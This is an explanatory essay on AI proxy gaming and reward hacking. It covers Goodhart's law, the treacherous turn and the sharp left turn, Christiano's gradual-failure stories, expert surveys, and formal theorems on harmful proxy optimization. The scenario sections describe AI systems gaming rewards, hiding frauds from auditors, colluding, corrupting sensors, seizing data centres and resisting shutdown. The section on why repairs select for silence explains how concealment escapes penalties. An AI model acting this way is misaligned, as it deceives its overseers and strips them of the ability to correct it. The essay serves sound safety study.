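# How steadily growing proxy exploitation by AI systems could end in catastrophe without a sudden turn

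## What is proxy exploitation, and why might gradual failure seem safe?

Proxy exploitation, or proxy gaming, means raising a measurable quantity in ways that do not serve, or that damage, the goal it stood for. Firms and public bodies have struggled with it for as long as they have rewarded people by numbers. It matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because developers train AI systems by scoring their outputs and strengthening whatever scores well, and the score is only a stand-in for what people want. Most recorded cases did no serious harm. Some researchers nevertheless fear that the same fault, growing a little each year across many systems, could end in catastrophe without any AI visibly turning on its makers. Others find a slow failure reassuring because people can watch it develop and correct it.

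### Measures and what they stand for

Wentworth, in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), imagines a software executive who worries about faults in the company's products. The executive pays developers for changes that lower the rate of error messages on a manager's dashboard and docks their pay for changes that raise it. Developers can earn the bonus by repairing faults, but they can also earn it by writing software that fails without reporting an error. The error rate on the dashboard falls, but customers still meet the same faults, and probably more over time, because nobody at the company sees them anymore.

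The rate of error messages is the proxy, a measurable quantity that people use in place of what they actually want. The true objective is what they want and would still want if they fully understood the situation, which here is software that works. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its target once somebody optimizes it. Error messages, for example, were a fair guide to quality until money depended on them. Wentworth points out that selection pressure alone can cause this, even if no developer means to cheat. A firm that promotes whoever has the cleanest dashboard will fill up with people whose habits keep dashboards clean.

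Reward hacking is a form of proxy gaming in which an AI system exploits the score that people use to train or test it. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2024) recounts a 2017 case in which researchers used human supervisors' judgments to train a system to grab a ball with a claw. The system learned to hold the claw between the camera and the ball, which looked like a grasp, and the supervisors gave it high marks. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) lists other cases, including a program in a racing game that spun in circles collecting points and never finished the race, and language models that passed software tests by writing in the expected answers.

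Training repeats a loop in which the model produces an output, an evaluator scores it with a number (the reward), and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal parameters so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) sorts evaluators by the source of the reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a separate reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and its predictions serve as the reward for the main model. Developers also replace the human raters with an AI judge or, in mathematics and programming, an automatic checker. All of these methods lose information. Human raters tend to approve of an authoritative tone, and an AI judge passes on its own blind spots. A checker that sees only the final answer gives a lucky guess with invented reasoning the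 same mark as a sound proof.

Wang and colleagues write $r^*(x,y)$ for the true value of an output $y$ in response to a prompt $x$, and $\tilde{r}(x,y)$ for the reward that training uses. They call the reward misspecified when it fails to rank outputs as the true value does. Suppose that a frank "I don't know" is worth 6 and scores 5, while a confident falsehood is worth 1 and scores 8. Training on the score will favour the falsehood. The difference

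$$\Delta(x,y) = r^*(x,y) - \tilde{r}(x,y)$$

is what they call the proxy gap, and reward hacking, in their definition, is a shift in the model's behaviour towards outputs that maximize $\tilde{r}$ while $r^*$ declines. Early in training the two usually rise together. Harder optimization moves the model towards unusual outputs, of which the evaluator saw few examples when it learned to score, and there surface features can dominate the mark. A proxy can also fail more mildly, by yielding less than people hoped for without making anything worse, and theorists have worked out some of the conditions that separate the two results.

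In all these cases the system pursues the objective it was trained on, but that objective is flawed. Researchers call this an outer alignment failure. A system can also fail when the objective is right. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes systems that competently pursue a different goal, one that produced good performance in training but produces bad performance in new situations. Ngo and colleagues give the example of a toy world in which a program was correctly rewarded for opening boxes, each of which took one key. There were more boxes than keys in training, so collecting every key was a good policy. When the program was tested with more keys than boxes, it kept collecting keys it had no use for.

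Stories of gradual failure depend mostly on outer alignment failure, though the distinction between outer and inner alignment failure is not sharp. Raters may make the same mistake across many kinds of tasks, such as giving higher scores to false claims they believe. Ngo and colleagues think a system could then acquire the goal of being as convincing as possible and pursue it even when nobody is scoring its output.

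### The sudden turn

The best-known accounts of AI catastrophe involve an abrupt change. In *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom named one of them the treacherous turn. He imagines years in which automated vehicles and weapons become safer as they become smarter, leading engineers to conclude that smarter AI is safer. A more general AI then behaves well in every test its makers devise. It cooperates while it is weak, then strikes "without warning or provocation" once it is strong enough to prevail.

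The AI may have planned this all along, but Bostrom also describes a sudden turn that needs no long deception. If an AI's goal is to make its project's sponsor happy, at first it can do so only by giving helpful answers and earning money. When it becomes more capable, it can use a more reliable method, which is to implant electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain. This sudden turn is also a case of proxy exploitation. Sudden and gradual failures can therefore have the same underlying fault, though they differ in how much people see beforehand and how long they have to act.

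Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), describes a "sharp left turn", which also does not depend on a plot. He claims that capabilities generalize better than alignment, so an AI can carry its skill into unfamiliar domains without its good conduct. His main analogy is evolution. Natural selection favoured hunger and sexual desire because they led human ancestors to leave offspring. When the descendants became able to reason about almost anything, they kept these drives but invented condoms to avoid having offspring. Soares imagines a company that has trained its systems to accept shutdown and to answer moral questions correctly. When one of them becomes competent far outside its training, in fields such as physics and bioengineering, this restraint fails. He argues that many different tasks teach the same lessons about accurate thinking, but nothing comparable draws a system's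 goals towards those of its makers.

This view is contested. *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, a later review of the debate, presents the opposite case that alignment generalizes farther than capabilities. It attributes part of the disagreement to how much autonomy or supervision each side assumes, though its conclusion is still mostly pessimistic.

A sudden turn is frightening because people get no useful warning and no chance to learn by trial and error. Bostrom and Soares both predict that a system will behave well before the turn, so good behaviour is little evidence against one. Soares expects results on alignment tests to improve and create a false sense of security, and he concedes that on his model people who are sceptical now may remain so until it is too late. He calls this property inconvenient, and it also makes the model hard to test. When the turn comes, the system is already strong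 enough to defeat attempts to stop it.

### The gradualist argument

Without a sudden turn, it seems that developers could again rely on trial and error. In Wentworth's summary of this view, which he goes on to dispute, engineers try a design, see what goes wrong and improve it, and people can probably fix problems as long as they can see them. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Google DeepMind use similar reasoning in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which covers their plans for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches skilled people across a wide range of tasks. They assume "approximate continuity", meaning that general AI abilities will not make large jumps while inputs such as computing power and research effort rise gradually. They infer that developers can test their methods step by step and catch flawed assumptions along the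 way.

The record offers some support too. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, accept that most published examples of reward hacking are benign and that a change to the objective typically resolves them, although they go on to argue that the same fault becomes catastrophic in sufficiently capable systems. Put together, the reassuring thoughts make up the gradualist argument, which has four claims:

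1. Gaming starts small.
2. It stays visible.
3. Once people see it, they correct it.
4. Correction remains possible.

Each claim has to mean more than it first appears to if safety is to follow.

It is fairly well documented that gaming starts small, with harmless cases such as the claw placed in front of a camera. But for gradual failure to be safe, gaming must also grow slowly enough for people to respond. Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind assume that progress is continuous relative to inputs, but they expressly do not assume any limit on its speed in calendar time, because they find it plausible that AI systems will automate research and accelerate their own improvement. Gaming could therefore grow smoothly and still go from a nuisance to a disaster between two meetings of a regulator.

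The gaming that matters has to be visible to people who can judge it and act. A steady supply of visible cases is not enough, because the software executive may have plenty of visible errors to repair in the first month while the hidden ones do the damage later. Ngo and colleagues describe the same effect in AI training, where supervisors who penalize the misbehaviour they catch also reward the misbehaviour they miss. A cleaner record can therefore mean either better conduct or subtler gaming. Slowness can also hide harm. Wentworth's example is leaded petrol, whose damage no laboratory test could have shown because it took decades of large-scale use to appear.

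Correction means changing, retraining, restricting or switching off a system after people find a fault. Whether this happens depends on people and institutions. Whoever finds the fault must have the authority to act and be willing to accept the resulting losses, even if rivals leave their own systems alone. The correction must also fix the cause of the fault. Wentworth thinks one of the most likely failures is that an organization sees problems in advance, trains its system until the organization can no longer see them, and is left with problems that are harder to notice.

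People must also remain able and willing to correct AI systems for the whole period. A developer may be able to fix a faulty chatbot with one more round of training. If hospitals, banks and armies come to depend on AI systems, switching those systems off may be possible but as disruptive as switching off the electricity grid. Wentworth quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who expects improvised repairs to work for a while and then fail as repair becomes too difficult for human reasoning.

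For the contrary stories to hold, only one of these four claims has to be false. Someone who is 90 per cent confident in each claim, and treats them as independent, should be about 66 per cent confident in all four. But the claims are not independent, because people cannot correct gaming that they do not see, and every delay in correcting it gives dependence on the system time to grow. Timing matters as much, because a lapse does permanent damage only if it lasts until people can no longer repair the result. A defender of the argument can therefore admit many lapses, provided that people recover from each one while the stakes are still low. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025), written partly in response to Wentworth, considers whether careful iteration could lead from a somewhat powerful AI that is more or less under control to one that fully accepts correction. Even its author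 thinks that an attempt to build a superintelligence of that kind would probably fail.

Wentworth raises an obvious objection to his own argument, which is that organizations create incentives to hide problems all the time, and humanity is still here. He agrees that organizations do this, but answers that the human species is hard to wipe out with twentieth-century capabilities. If he is right, humanity has survived a long history of proxy gaming mainly because the means available were limited, and that history is weak evidence about whether we would survive gaming by systems that can do much more.

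### Extinction, loss of control and ordinary harm

Catastrophe can mean human extinction, or it can mean that people permanently lose the ability to steer their future while remaining alive, perhaps even comfortable. Readers easily confuse the two. After Christiano (2019) published his stories of gradual failure in *What failure looks like*, a Vox article presented the first of them as a picture of human irrelevance that stops short of extinction. Carl Shulman objected in a comment under the post that its wording misled readers about how the stories end, with AI systems in control of military force and humanity unable to fight back. Christiano agreed that he had not made the end state clear. He still put the decisive moment earlier, when events escape human control, because by the time robot armies are killing people it is far too late to act. On that view, people have to prevent the loss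 of control whether or not extinction follows.

Both differ from harm that is merely very large. Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind plan against "severe harm", which covers any incident consequential enough to harm humanity significantly, but humanity could recover from many of those incidents. For example, leaded petrol did great damage before people eventually stopped using it in cars.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, distinguish catastrophe from lesser failures by comparing outcomes with two reference points. The first is a baseline, the value that people would enjoy if nobody deployed the AI. An AI that falls short of the best possible result but still beats the baseline is only suboptimal. A robot that knocks over a vase leaves things below the baseline, which is detrimental but hardly catastrophic. The second reference point,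 the "orthogonal value", is much lower. It is the value of a course of events that has nothing to do with human preferences, roughly as if people had never improved their surroundings. The further an outcome falls from the baseline towards the orthogonal value, the more catastrophic it is. Their totals cover the whole future, with later periods counting for less, so damage that people soon repair weighs less than damage that stays. However, the measure does not separately account for who is in charge. A world in which people lived well but could never again change course might score close to the baseline, unless the measure gave weight to self-government, and it would still be a catastrophe in the sense of lost control.

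## How do the failure stories without a sudden turn unfold?

Paul Christiano has written two stories of gradual failure. Part I of his 2019 post follows society as a whole, and a story from 2021 follows a long run of scandals and repairs. Neither needs a war or an overnight leap in AI ability. When a reader of the 2019 post objected that AI could go wrong in too many ways for any single story to cover most of the risk, Christiano replied that he had described something close to business as usual because he wanted people to separate doubts about whether there is any risk from doubts about things that would make it worse, such as war or very fast progress.

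### Getting what you measure

Suppose a campaign wants Bob to vote for Alice. It can try many messages and keep the ones that work, or it can build a model that predicts Bob's behaviour and search for actions that end in a vote. Either way it soon learns whether it succeeded. Now suppose somebody wants to help Bob work out whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants. No result comes in next week to score the advice against, so trial and error can't do the job. The adviser has to understand the question. Christiano gives five pairs of goals that differ in this way:

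| Easy to measure | Hard to measure |
|---|---|
| Persuading someone | Helping them work out what is true |
| Reducing their feeling of uncertainty | Increasing their knowledge of the world |
| Raising the life satisfaction they report | Helping them live a good life |
| Reducing reported crime | Preventing crime |
| Increasing their wealth on paper | Increasing their effective control over resources |

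Institutions already favor goals that are easy to measure. Machine learning widens the gap because it tries huge numbers of strategies against a score, and hard-to-measure goals don't supply one. This matters even if AI makes nobody worse at pursuing those goals. At present, people have real power to steer events by thinking and talking about the future they want. Christiano expects that power to shrink in relative terms as optimization towards measurable goals becomes far stronger than human deliberation.

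He describes how the proxies used by four institutions fail. Companies treat profit as the measure of value to consumers, and eventually earn most of it through manipulation of customers, regulatory capture, extortion and theft. Police forces reduce complaints and raise the public's reported sense of security, but in the end they do this by hiding their failures and coercing people who might complain. Legislators need to appear to address problems, which becomes easiest when voters can no longer perceive the problems. Investors might have used their profits to fix some of this, but their advisers manipulate them into believing that their money has had an effect.

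At first, people can see such abuses and stop them. Imagine a city whose automated police system keeps complaints down by making the complaint form hard to find. The city can fix the form and add a yearly survey of residents. If the system then learns to reassure the people who answer surveys, the city can send inspectors. Each safeguard is harder to design than the last, and in Christiano's account the work eventually becomes too complex for human reasoning. The city then has to design its safeguards by trial and error too, which requires a score, perhaps the number of scandals that come out over the next five years. That score is better than the complaint count but is still a proxy. By this stage, large reforms also meet resistance because they obstruct the simple goals that millions of automated systems are pursuing.

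Christiano doubts that there will be any one moment when everybody agrees that things have gone wrong. Much of the public has a vague sense of it and may push for reform, without knowing what to aim at. A state that really slows down falls behind economically and militarily. Educated opinion is honestly divided, because people are getting richer and the trouble resembles things they have always lived with, such as corporate lobbying. It is a fair question at that stage whether the purposes of the AI systems are so much worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials. So people in this world can still see a good deal. What they lack is a way to turn it into a correction that works, and they end up with no real influence over where society is going. (Part II of the post describes a more abrupt breakdown, caused by systems that seek influence for themselves.)

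This story is hard to test because it has no dates and no worked example. It depends heavily on one claim, that when people cannot design a safeguard by understanding the problem, they will design it by optimizing another measure.

### A world with no reports of trouble

Christiano works out that step in detail in *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), which he posted shortly after Andrew Critch published a similar story about a "production web" of automated companies. Christiano assumes that in new situations the systems keep doing what training rewarded, which is making things look good to people who judge with the help of other AI systems, so the failure in his story comes entirely from the objective.

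The story begins with a boom in which AI systems run factories, warehouses and shipping, and choose investments based on audits written by other AI systems. Investors are afraid of missing out. Defence contractors use AI to design drones, and American policy-makers worry most about falling a few years behind China. People can still follow what is happening, and many are making a lot of money.

Then the people who have to approve the designs can no longer evaluate them. Managers cannot tell why one robot is better than another, or how much robustness a factory design gives up to cut costs. The case for an investment depends on predictions about the economy that no human analyst can assess. So people judge by results. Amazon pays its shareholders, customers like the products, account balances go up, and American cities come through elaborate war games unharmed.

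Scandals follow. A financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme, and the client can't get it out. A factory colludes with its auditors to report an excellent quarter with no revenue behind it. In a war game, the defending drones let the enemy take a city because the drones can corrupt the city's communications and make everything there look fine.

None of this is hard to fix. If a fund later turns out to be fraudulent, the adviser's training includes a large penalty, and there is enough data about fraud for the systems to learn to avoid whatever people would eventually recognize as fraud. Corrected audit figures replace the false ones, again with a penalty. The army checks on the city by satellite. Other auditors check the auditors' work, and cameras in their offices would show anyone threatening them. If someone corrupts the link to one camera, a hundred others can record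 it.

Meanwhile the automated economy grows, mostly to supply itself. Automated factories make components for other automated factories, and chief executives sound well informed because AI assistants write their talking points. When untraceable drones threaten to steal, kidnap and extort, regulators respond with more cameras and complicated bookkeeping. Somebody then always pays for the damage, and every AI system learns not to cause it. People can tell they are safe, even though they don't understand how the rules work.

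At first, watchdog systems explain to people why some development is dangerous, and people act on the warnings. Later, the watchdogs can frighten people about anything. Ordinary AI auditors report that all is well, while auditors trained to be sceptical always report a problem but can't demonstrate it in terms humans understand. Investigators who take a factory apart find vast numbers of robots and can't tell what they are for.

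The defences would still stop any power grab that cameras would record, so the failure that gets past them is one that doesn't appear in any report. Machines insert vulnerabilities into sensors or destroy them too quickly for anyone to notice. They seize data centres, replace the training data with endless good news, and stop or kill the people who try to intervene.

| Stage | What people could still see | What people could still change |
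|---|---|---|
| Boom | How the new businesses work and why investors fund them | Almost anything, though fear of China discourages delay |
| Judging by results | Profits, products and war-game scores, but not the reasons behind a design | Which results they reward |
| Scandals and repairs | Frauds, once they come to light | Penalties, audits and the number of sensors |
| An economy that supplies itself | That they no longer understand most of it | They could shut it down, but at the price of military irrelevance unless China did the same |
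| Automated accountability | Whether anyone is dying or losing property | The rules, as long as new ones do not reduce competitiveness |
| Numbness to warnings | Many warnings, with no way to tell true from false | Very little, because monitoring is now too sophisticated for them to direct |
| Loss of the sensors | Good news | Nothing |

People in this story lose the ability to judge what they see long before they lose the power to act. Midway through, they could still leave the new factories idle while experts worked out what was going on. They don't, partly because of China and partly because life is good and nobody can point to the harm. Eventually they lose the power to act too. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano explained that once people have built a collective system much more powerful than themselves, they have no alternative to it, and it could stop them from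 dismantling it. By then AI systems do almost everything in the world, and they do not want the changes undone.

### Why repairs can select for silence

A penalty for bad behaviour can only fall on the behaviour that somebody detects. Let $N$ be the number of frauds that AI systems commit in a year and $p$ the share that people discover, so that the penalties fall on

$$R = N \times p.$$

Suppose AI systems commit 100 frauds and people discover 90 of them. After a round of repairs, people discover only 9. The systems may now commit 10 frauds, of which people still find 90 per cent, or they may commit 90, of which people find 10 per cent. People see the same reports and training applies the same penalties in both cases, although the second has nine times as much fraud.

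Penalties alone do not favour concealment, because an honest system avoids them just as well as a skilful cheat. The cheat gains an advantage when people also reward other things. If owners also train their systems for profit, for example, a system that commits only the frauds nobody will discover earns more than an honest one and incurs no more penalties. Auditing later helps because a deception then has to last longer, but one that is never discovered scores the same as honesty at every audit.

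How much this matters depends on whether hiding problems is easier than behaving well. In Christiano's story, it isn't for a long time. While people build the first layers of monitoring, they still understand the world outside, so little could go badly wrong without causing a report. Because the repairs make life safer, people trust them and build more. Hiding becomes easier later, though the reports stay as good as before. By then, machines have built most of the sensors and the communications network, and AI systems whose "only real goal" is that nobody ever reports a problem maintain the rules that should stop anyone from raising a private army.

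Using AI systems to design better sensors doesn't fully solve the problem, because people have to score the designs using existing sensors or reports they expect to receive later. An automated designer can produce cameras that are cheaper, sharper and harder to break, but no score would lead it to build a sensor for a kind of trouble that none of the existing measures would ever register. In the story, people can escape this limit only by thinking, either to anticipate a new danger or to tell true frightening stories from false ones. They can do this throughout, but too slowly to keep up with the automated economy.

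Wentworth's software executive could have learned the truth by asking customers. Christiano's story has no such outside check, because the whole economy is too complicated for anyone to inspect.

People could train AI systems as inspectors and offer them large rewards for revealing other systems' plots, but this works only if people can tell true accusations from false ones. Christiano uses the sceptical auditors to show that, in his story, they can't. If an inspector could produce evidence that people could check, they would have a warning they could act on, and the story would probably stop there. Christiano assumes that such evidence runs out, which is a substantial assumption about what AI systems could explain to people.

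### Christiano's doubts about his own story

Christiano expects events to go differently from his 2021 story. In the story, alignment is somewhat harder and the outcome worse than he expects, but society handles AI more competently, and inner alignment, which concerns whether a system really pursues the objective it was trained on, is a surprisingly small problem. He puts the story at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile on each of these dimensions. These percentiles are not the probability that the story comes true, and multiplying them wouldn't give that probability, because the dimensions may be related. He thinks it more likely that society would be less competent and unified, and that AI systems would commit fraud and theft everywhere until the mechanisms for correcting them collapsed, which would be an earlier and much more visible failure.

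He also considers systems that generalize from their training in a different way. One might care about the data its own training process receives, in which case it need only seize the machines it runs on, not every sensor in the world. Another might have an unrelated goal and behave well in training to gain power later. He thinks such failures would usually come sooner. They would leave more options for a technical fix, but extra sensors would help much less. He acknowledges that some researchers, for example at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would find his own version highly implausible for that reason.

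Christiano writes that a much faster transition would make his story much scarier, and that a much slower one would make it significantly less scary, mostly because people would have time to solve the problems. He guesses that 3 to 30 years would pass between a world that is "kind of weird" and one that AI has transformed completely, depending partly on what counts as weird. He centred the story on about three years, which felt a little fast to him. His 2019 post has a similar caveat, but adds that he is afraid even if people have several years. Christiano therefore gives some support to the gradualist argument, although he wrote the best-known stories against it. His story is gradual in that no single step is decisive, but a legislature might pass only one or two major laws in the time it takes.

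Christiano left alignment research out of the story, although he expects a huge amount of it, including work by powerful AI assistants. He thinks there is a reasonable chance that alignment is not very tractable, in which case things could go as he describes, but he also says that a lot depends on how the research goes.

His sense of how much time is left has changed. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes him as seeing a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". The quote is about when control might be lost, and it fits a sudden failure as well as a gradual one.

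### How likely other researchers find such stories

For *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), Clarke, Carlier and Schuett asked 135 researchers at organisations working on AI safety and governance which scenarios they found most likely. They ran the survey in August 2020, before the 2021 story appeared, and 75 researchers replied. Respondents had to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and divide the probability among five scenarios and an "other" option. The five scenarios were Parts I and II of Christiano's 2019 post, a single hostile superintelligence that quickly becomes capable of world domination, a war that AI made worse, and deliberate misuse.

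The five scenarios had similar median answers, between 10 and 12.5 per cent, while "other" had a median of 20 per cent. Individuals disagreed widely, and for every scenario at least one respondent gave a figure of 70 per cent or more. Respondents also had little confidence in their answers, with a median self-rating of 2 on a scale from 0 (answers chosen at random) to 6 (as certain as one is about the odds of a fair die).

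Respondents were told to assume that a catastrophe had occurred when giving these estimates. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, which draws on the full paper, gives the same group's median estimate for any AI catastrophe as about 10 per cent, with individual answers from 0.1 to 100 per cent. Multiplying the two medians gives Part I a probability of roughly 1 per cent, though this is only a rough guide because medians do not strictly multiply. The survey's wording also affects the figure. Clarke and colleagues described people permanently losing "some influence" over the future, which raises the figure because it is milder than losing control. They also told respondents to exclude any case in which a superintelligence or influence-seeking systems took over as well, which lowers it. Someone who expected proxy gaming to weaken human control until other systems seized it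 would have counted that probability under a different category.

Later surveys cover many more people but give less detail about how a catastrophe would unfold. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports on a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in autumn 2023, each of whom answered a selection of the questions. Of those who read a summary of Stuart Russell's argument that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want", 54 per cent called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. About 82 per cent of those who answered a question on AI in 2043 thought that some leading systems would be likely or very likely to find unexpected ways to achieve goals. Taking actions to gain power was the only one of eleven traits whose median rating fell below an even chance. Only 20 per cent of respondents to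 another question gave better than even odds that users in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for an AI system's choices. Many of these researchers therefore accept some parts of Christiano's stories, but an unexpected way to achieve a goal can be a good one, and the survey had no question about whether these parts would together lead to a catastrophe.

Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press account, describes the next survey in the series, which AI Impacts carried out in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The median estimate for human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment had risen from 5 per cent to 10 per cent, and the mean was 18.3 per cent. The question covers both sudden and gradual routes. The survey went to people who publish at academic venues, where researchers from the leading AI companies are probably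 underrepresented.

Field (2025) noted in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* that data were still lacking on which scenarios experts find most plausible. On whether correction remains possible, 35 per cent of the 111 experts he surveyed agreed that people can always just turn off AI systems that behave badly. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), academics averaged 2.93 and safety researchers 1.29, though the sample included only about ten safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship.

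Only a minority of AI safety specialists still seem to emphasize the gradual route. In the interviews behind *Big Picture AI Safety*, the most common account of an existential disaster was a takeover by unaligned AI, while some interviewees stressed gradual disempowerment, extreme inequality or the collapse of human institutions. However, gradual failure is now on the research agenda. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* counts passively ceding control as a form of loss of control, and lists a slow build-up of AI systems' economic, cultural and governmental influence as one possible cause.

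## When does optimizing a proxy do harm instead of merely falling short?

Christiano's stories assume that if people optimize hard enough for what they can measure, what they can't measure will get worse. An imperfect proxy doesn't guarantee this. A hospital that hires nurses by exam results will reject some good ones, but it will probably still hire better nurses than it would by choosing at random. For gradual gaming to end in catastrophe, optimizing the proxy has to leave people worse off than they were before.

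### Taking from what the proxy leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the world as a list of $L$ attributes that people care about. Utility rises with every attribute, but resources are limited, so at some point more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute has a minimum value. People give an AI system a proxy that counts only $J$ of the attributes, where $J < L$, and the system changes the world bit by bit until the proxy is as high as resources allow.

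In one example, a world has two attributes, $a$ and $b$, and five units of resources to divide between them, so $a + b = 5$. Utility is $\ln(a) + \ln(b)$, so each extra unit of an attribute adds less than the one before. The proxy counts only $a$.

| $a$ (the proxy) | $b$ | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1.39 |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.83 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.39 |
| 4.9 | 0.1 | −0.71 |

Until $a$ reaches 2.5, the proxy and utility rise together, so anyone who tested the proxy during this phase would conclude that it worked. By the time $a$ reaches 4, the proxy has quadrupled, but utility has fallen back to its starting level. The last 0.9 units then reduce utility by more than four times as much as the first 1.5 units raised it.

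The system has no reason to stop at 2.5. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if it settles anywhere, every attribute outside the proxy will be at its lowest possible value. If one were higher, the system could lower it a little, use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy counts, and get a higher score, so it would not have settled.

They illustrate this with a service that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but they put only the first two in the proxy because the others are harder to measure. Utility rises for a while, levels off and then falls quickly. The same thing happens whichever two attributes the designers choose.

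Their main theorem assumes that, for every level of utility $u$, the set of states that are both affordable and at least as good as $u$ is compact. Under this condition, pushing any incomplete proxy close enough to its maximum brings utility below any chosen $u$, however low, provided that some attribute outside the proxy can fall far enough. Loosely, compactness means that if you keep changing the world in any one direction, you eventually reach states that are either unaffordable or worse than $u$. This tends to hold when each attribute matters less, relative to its cost, the more of it people already have. The theorem also shows that without compactness, there is no such guarantee for every proxy.

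The proof starts with the feasible states whose utility is at least $u$. Compactness ensures that one of them has the highest proxy score. From that state, the system can raise its score by taking a little from an attribute outside the proxy. The new state scores higher than any state in the set, so its utility must be below $u$. In the worked example, utility is below 1 whenever $a$ exceeds about 4.38. Because $\ln(b)$ falls without limit as $b$ approaches zero, the same argument works for any other utility level.

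### How far the neglected attributes can fall

The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, thinks that compactness is the wrong condition, for two opposite reasons.

It is too weak because it doesn't establish that the proxy will do harm in any actual case. The theorem covers what would happen if some neglected attribute could fall far enough, and perhaps it can't. Neth gives an example in which compactness holds but utility still ends up slightly above its starting level, because the neglected attribute reaches its minimum before much damage is done. The same thing happens in the worked example if something stops $b$ from falling all the way. Starting again from $a = 1$ and a utility of 1.39:

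| Lowest possible $b$ | Final $a$ | Final utility | Shortfall from the best possible | Change from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3.5 | 1.66 | 0.17 | +0.27 |
| 1 | 4 | 1.39 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 4.9 | −0.71 | 2.55 | −2.10 |

With the floor at 1.5, optimizing the proxy falls short of the best result but still leaves people better off than if they had done nothing. With the floor at 0.1, optimizing the same proxy does serious harm. Neth calls the loss relative to the best possible outcome "ideal proxy loss" and the loss relative to the starting point "actual proxy loss". Only actual proxy loss distinguishes doing harm from falling short.

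Neth thinks compactness is also too strong, because it fails whenever there is a limit to how bad things can get. If utility can't go below some worst value, every state is at least that good, and the set in the theorem is no longer compact. Yet a proxy can still do damage in a world that has a worst outcome. Many people would regard human extinction as roughly such an outcome, and it would be odd if a theory of proxy failure stopped applying for that reason.

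He proposes two replacements. "Minimal Balance" holds if every state with the highest possible utility has at least one neglected attribute above its minimum. A system that maximizes the proxy then cannot reach the best outcome. "Actual Balance" holds if some neglected attribute is above its minimum today and every feasible state where that attribute is at its minimum is worse than today. Because maximizing the proxy drives neglected attributes to their minimum, people then end up worse off than they are today. In the worked example, Actual Balance holds only if $b$ can fall below 1.

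Actual Balance is easier to judge than compactness. Neth gives the example of a university department that rewards the number of papers its members publish. The department can probably tolerate a small drop in the average paper's significance, but if the papers had no significance at all, no number of them would make up for it. Similarly, society would probably be worse off than it is now if either people's freedom or their ability to find out what is going on were reduced to its minimum, whatever they gained in exchange.

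The model treats the floor (the lowest possible value) as fixed, but in practice greater capability may lower it. A company that wants to cut safety spending today can go only as far as inspectors, courts and customers allow, while an AI system that is better at evading inspectors can go further. A proxy that was only disappointing could then become harmful without anyone changing it. This fits Wentworth's suggestion that people have survived their proxies so far because they lacked the means to do worse.

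Neth's results, like those of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, describe where optimization ends up, not how long it takes. They also assume that nothing else intervenes. If other events keep disturbing the world, the system may never drive anything to its minimum, though Neth warns against relying on that.

### How often people would have to change the proxy

The analysis so far assumes that nobody changes the proxy. Defenders of the gradualist argument expect people to change it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also model this case, with people observing the world at regular intervals and then keeping the proxy, replacing it or switching the system off.

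Without further assumptions, the most people can guarantee themselves is zero gain, by switching the system off immediately. Otherwise, the system might destroy a huge amount of something the proxy leaves out for a tiny increase in its score, even before the first review. A stronger guarantee therefore starts from the assumption that the system is efficient, meaning that it takes from neglected attributes only to increase the ones the proxy includes.

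They then define the sensitivity of an attribute as the utility people would gain from a little more of it, relative to what it costs:

$$\text{sensitivity of } i = \frac{\partial U / \partial s_i}{\partial C / \partial s_i},$$

where $U$ is utility, $C$ is the cost of a state and $s_i$ is the amount of attribute $i$. In the worked example the sensitivities are $1/a$ and $1/b$. At the start, $a$ has a sensitivity of 1 and $b$ only 0.25, so people are right to put $a$ in the proxy. At 2.5 they are equal. At $a = 4$ the figures have swapped, and people should have switched to $b$ some time ago.

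If people always put the most sensitive attributes in the proxy, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a higher score will also mean higher utility, as long as the world stays close enough to where it was at the last review. Suppose the world moves at a speed of at most $\varepsilon$, people review the proxy every $\delta$ units of time, and the guarantee holds within a distance $r$. People are then safe if

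$$\varepsilon \times \delta < r.$$

If the system becomes ten times faster, they therefore have to review it ten times as often. In the worked example, if $a$ rises by 1.5 units a year, the first yearly review comes exactly when utility peaks. If $a$ rises by 3 units a year, the proxy has quadrupled by the first review and people are no worse off than before. Nothing looks wrong, but utility peaked six months earlier and is now falling steeply. At 3.9 units a year, utility is already −0.71 by the first review, so even smooth change can be too fast to correct.

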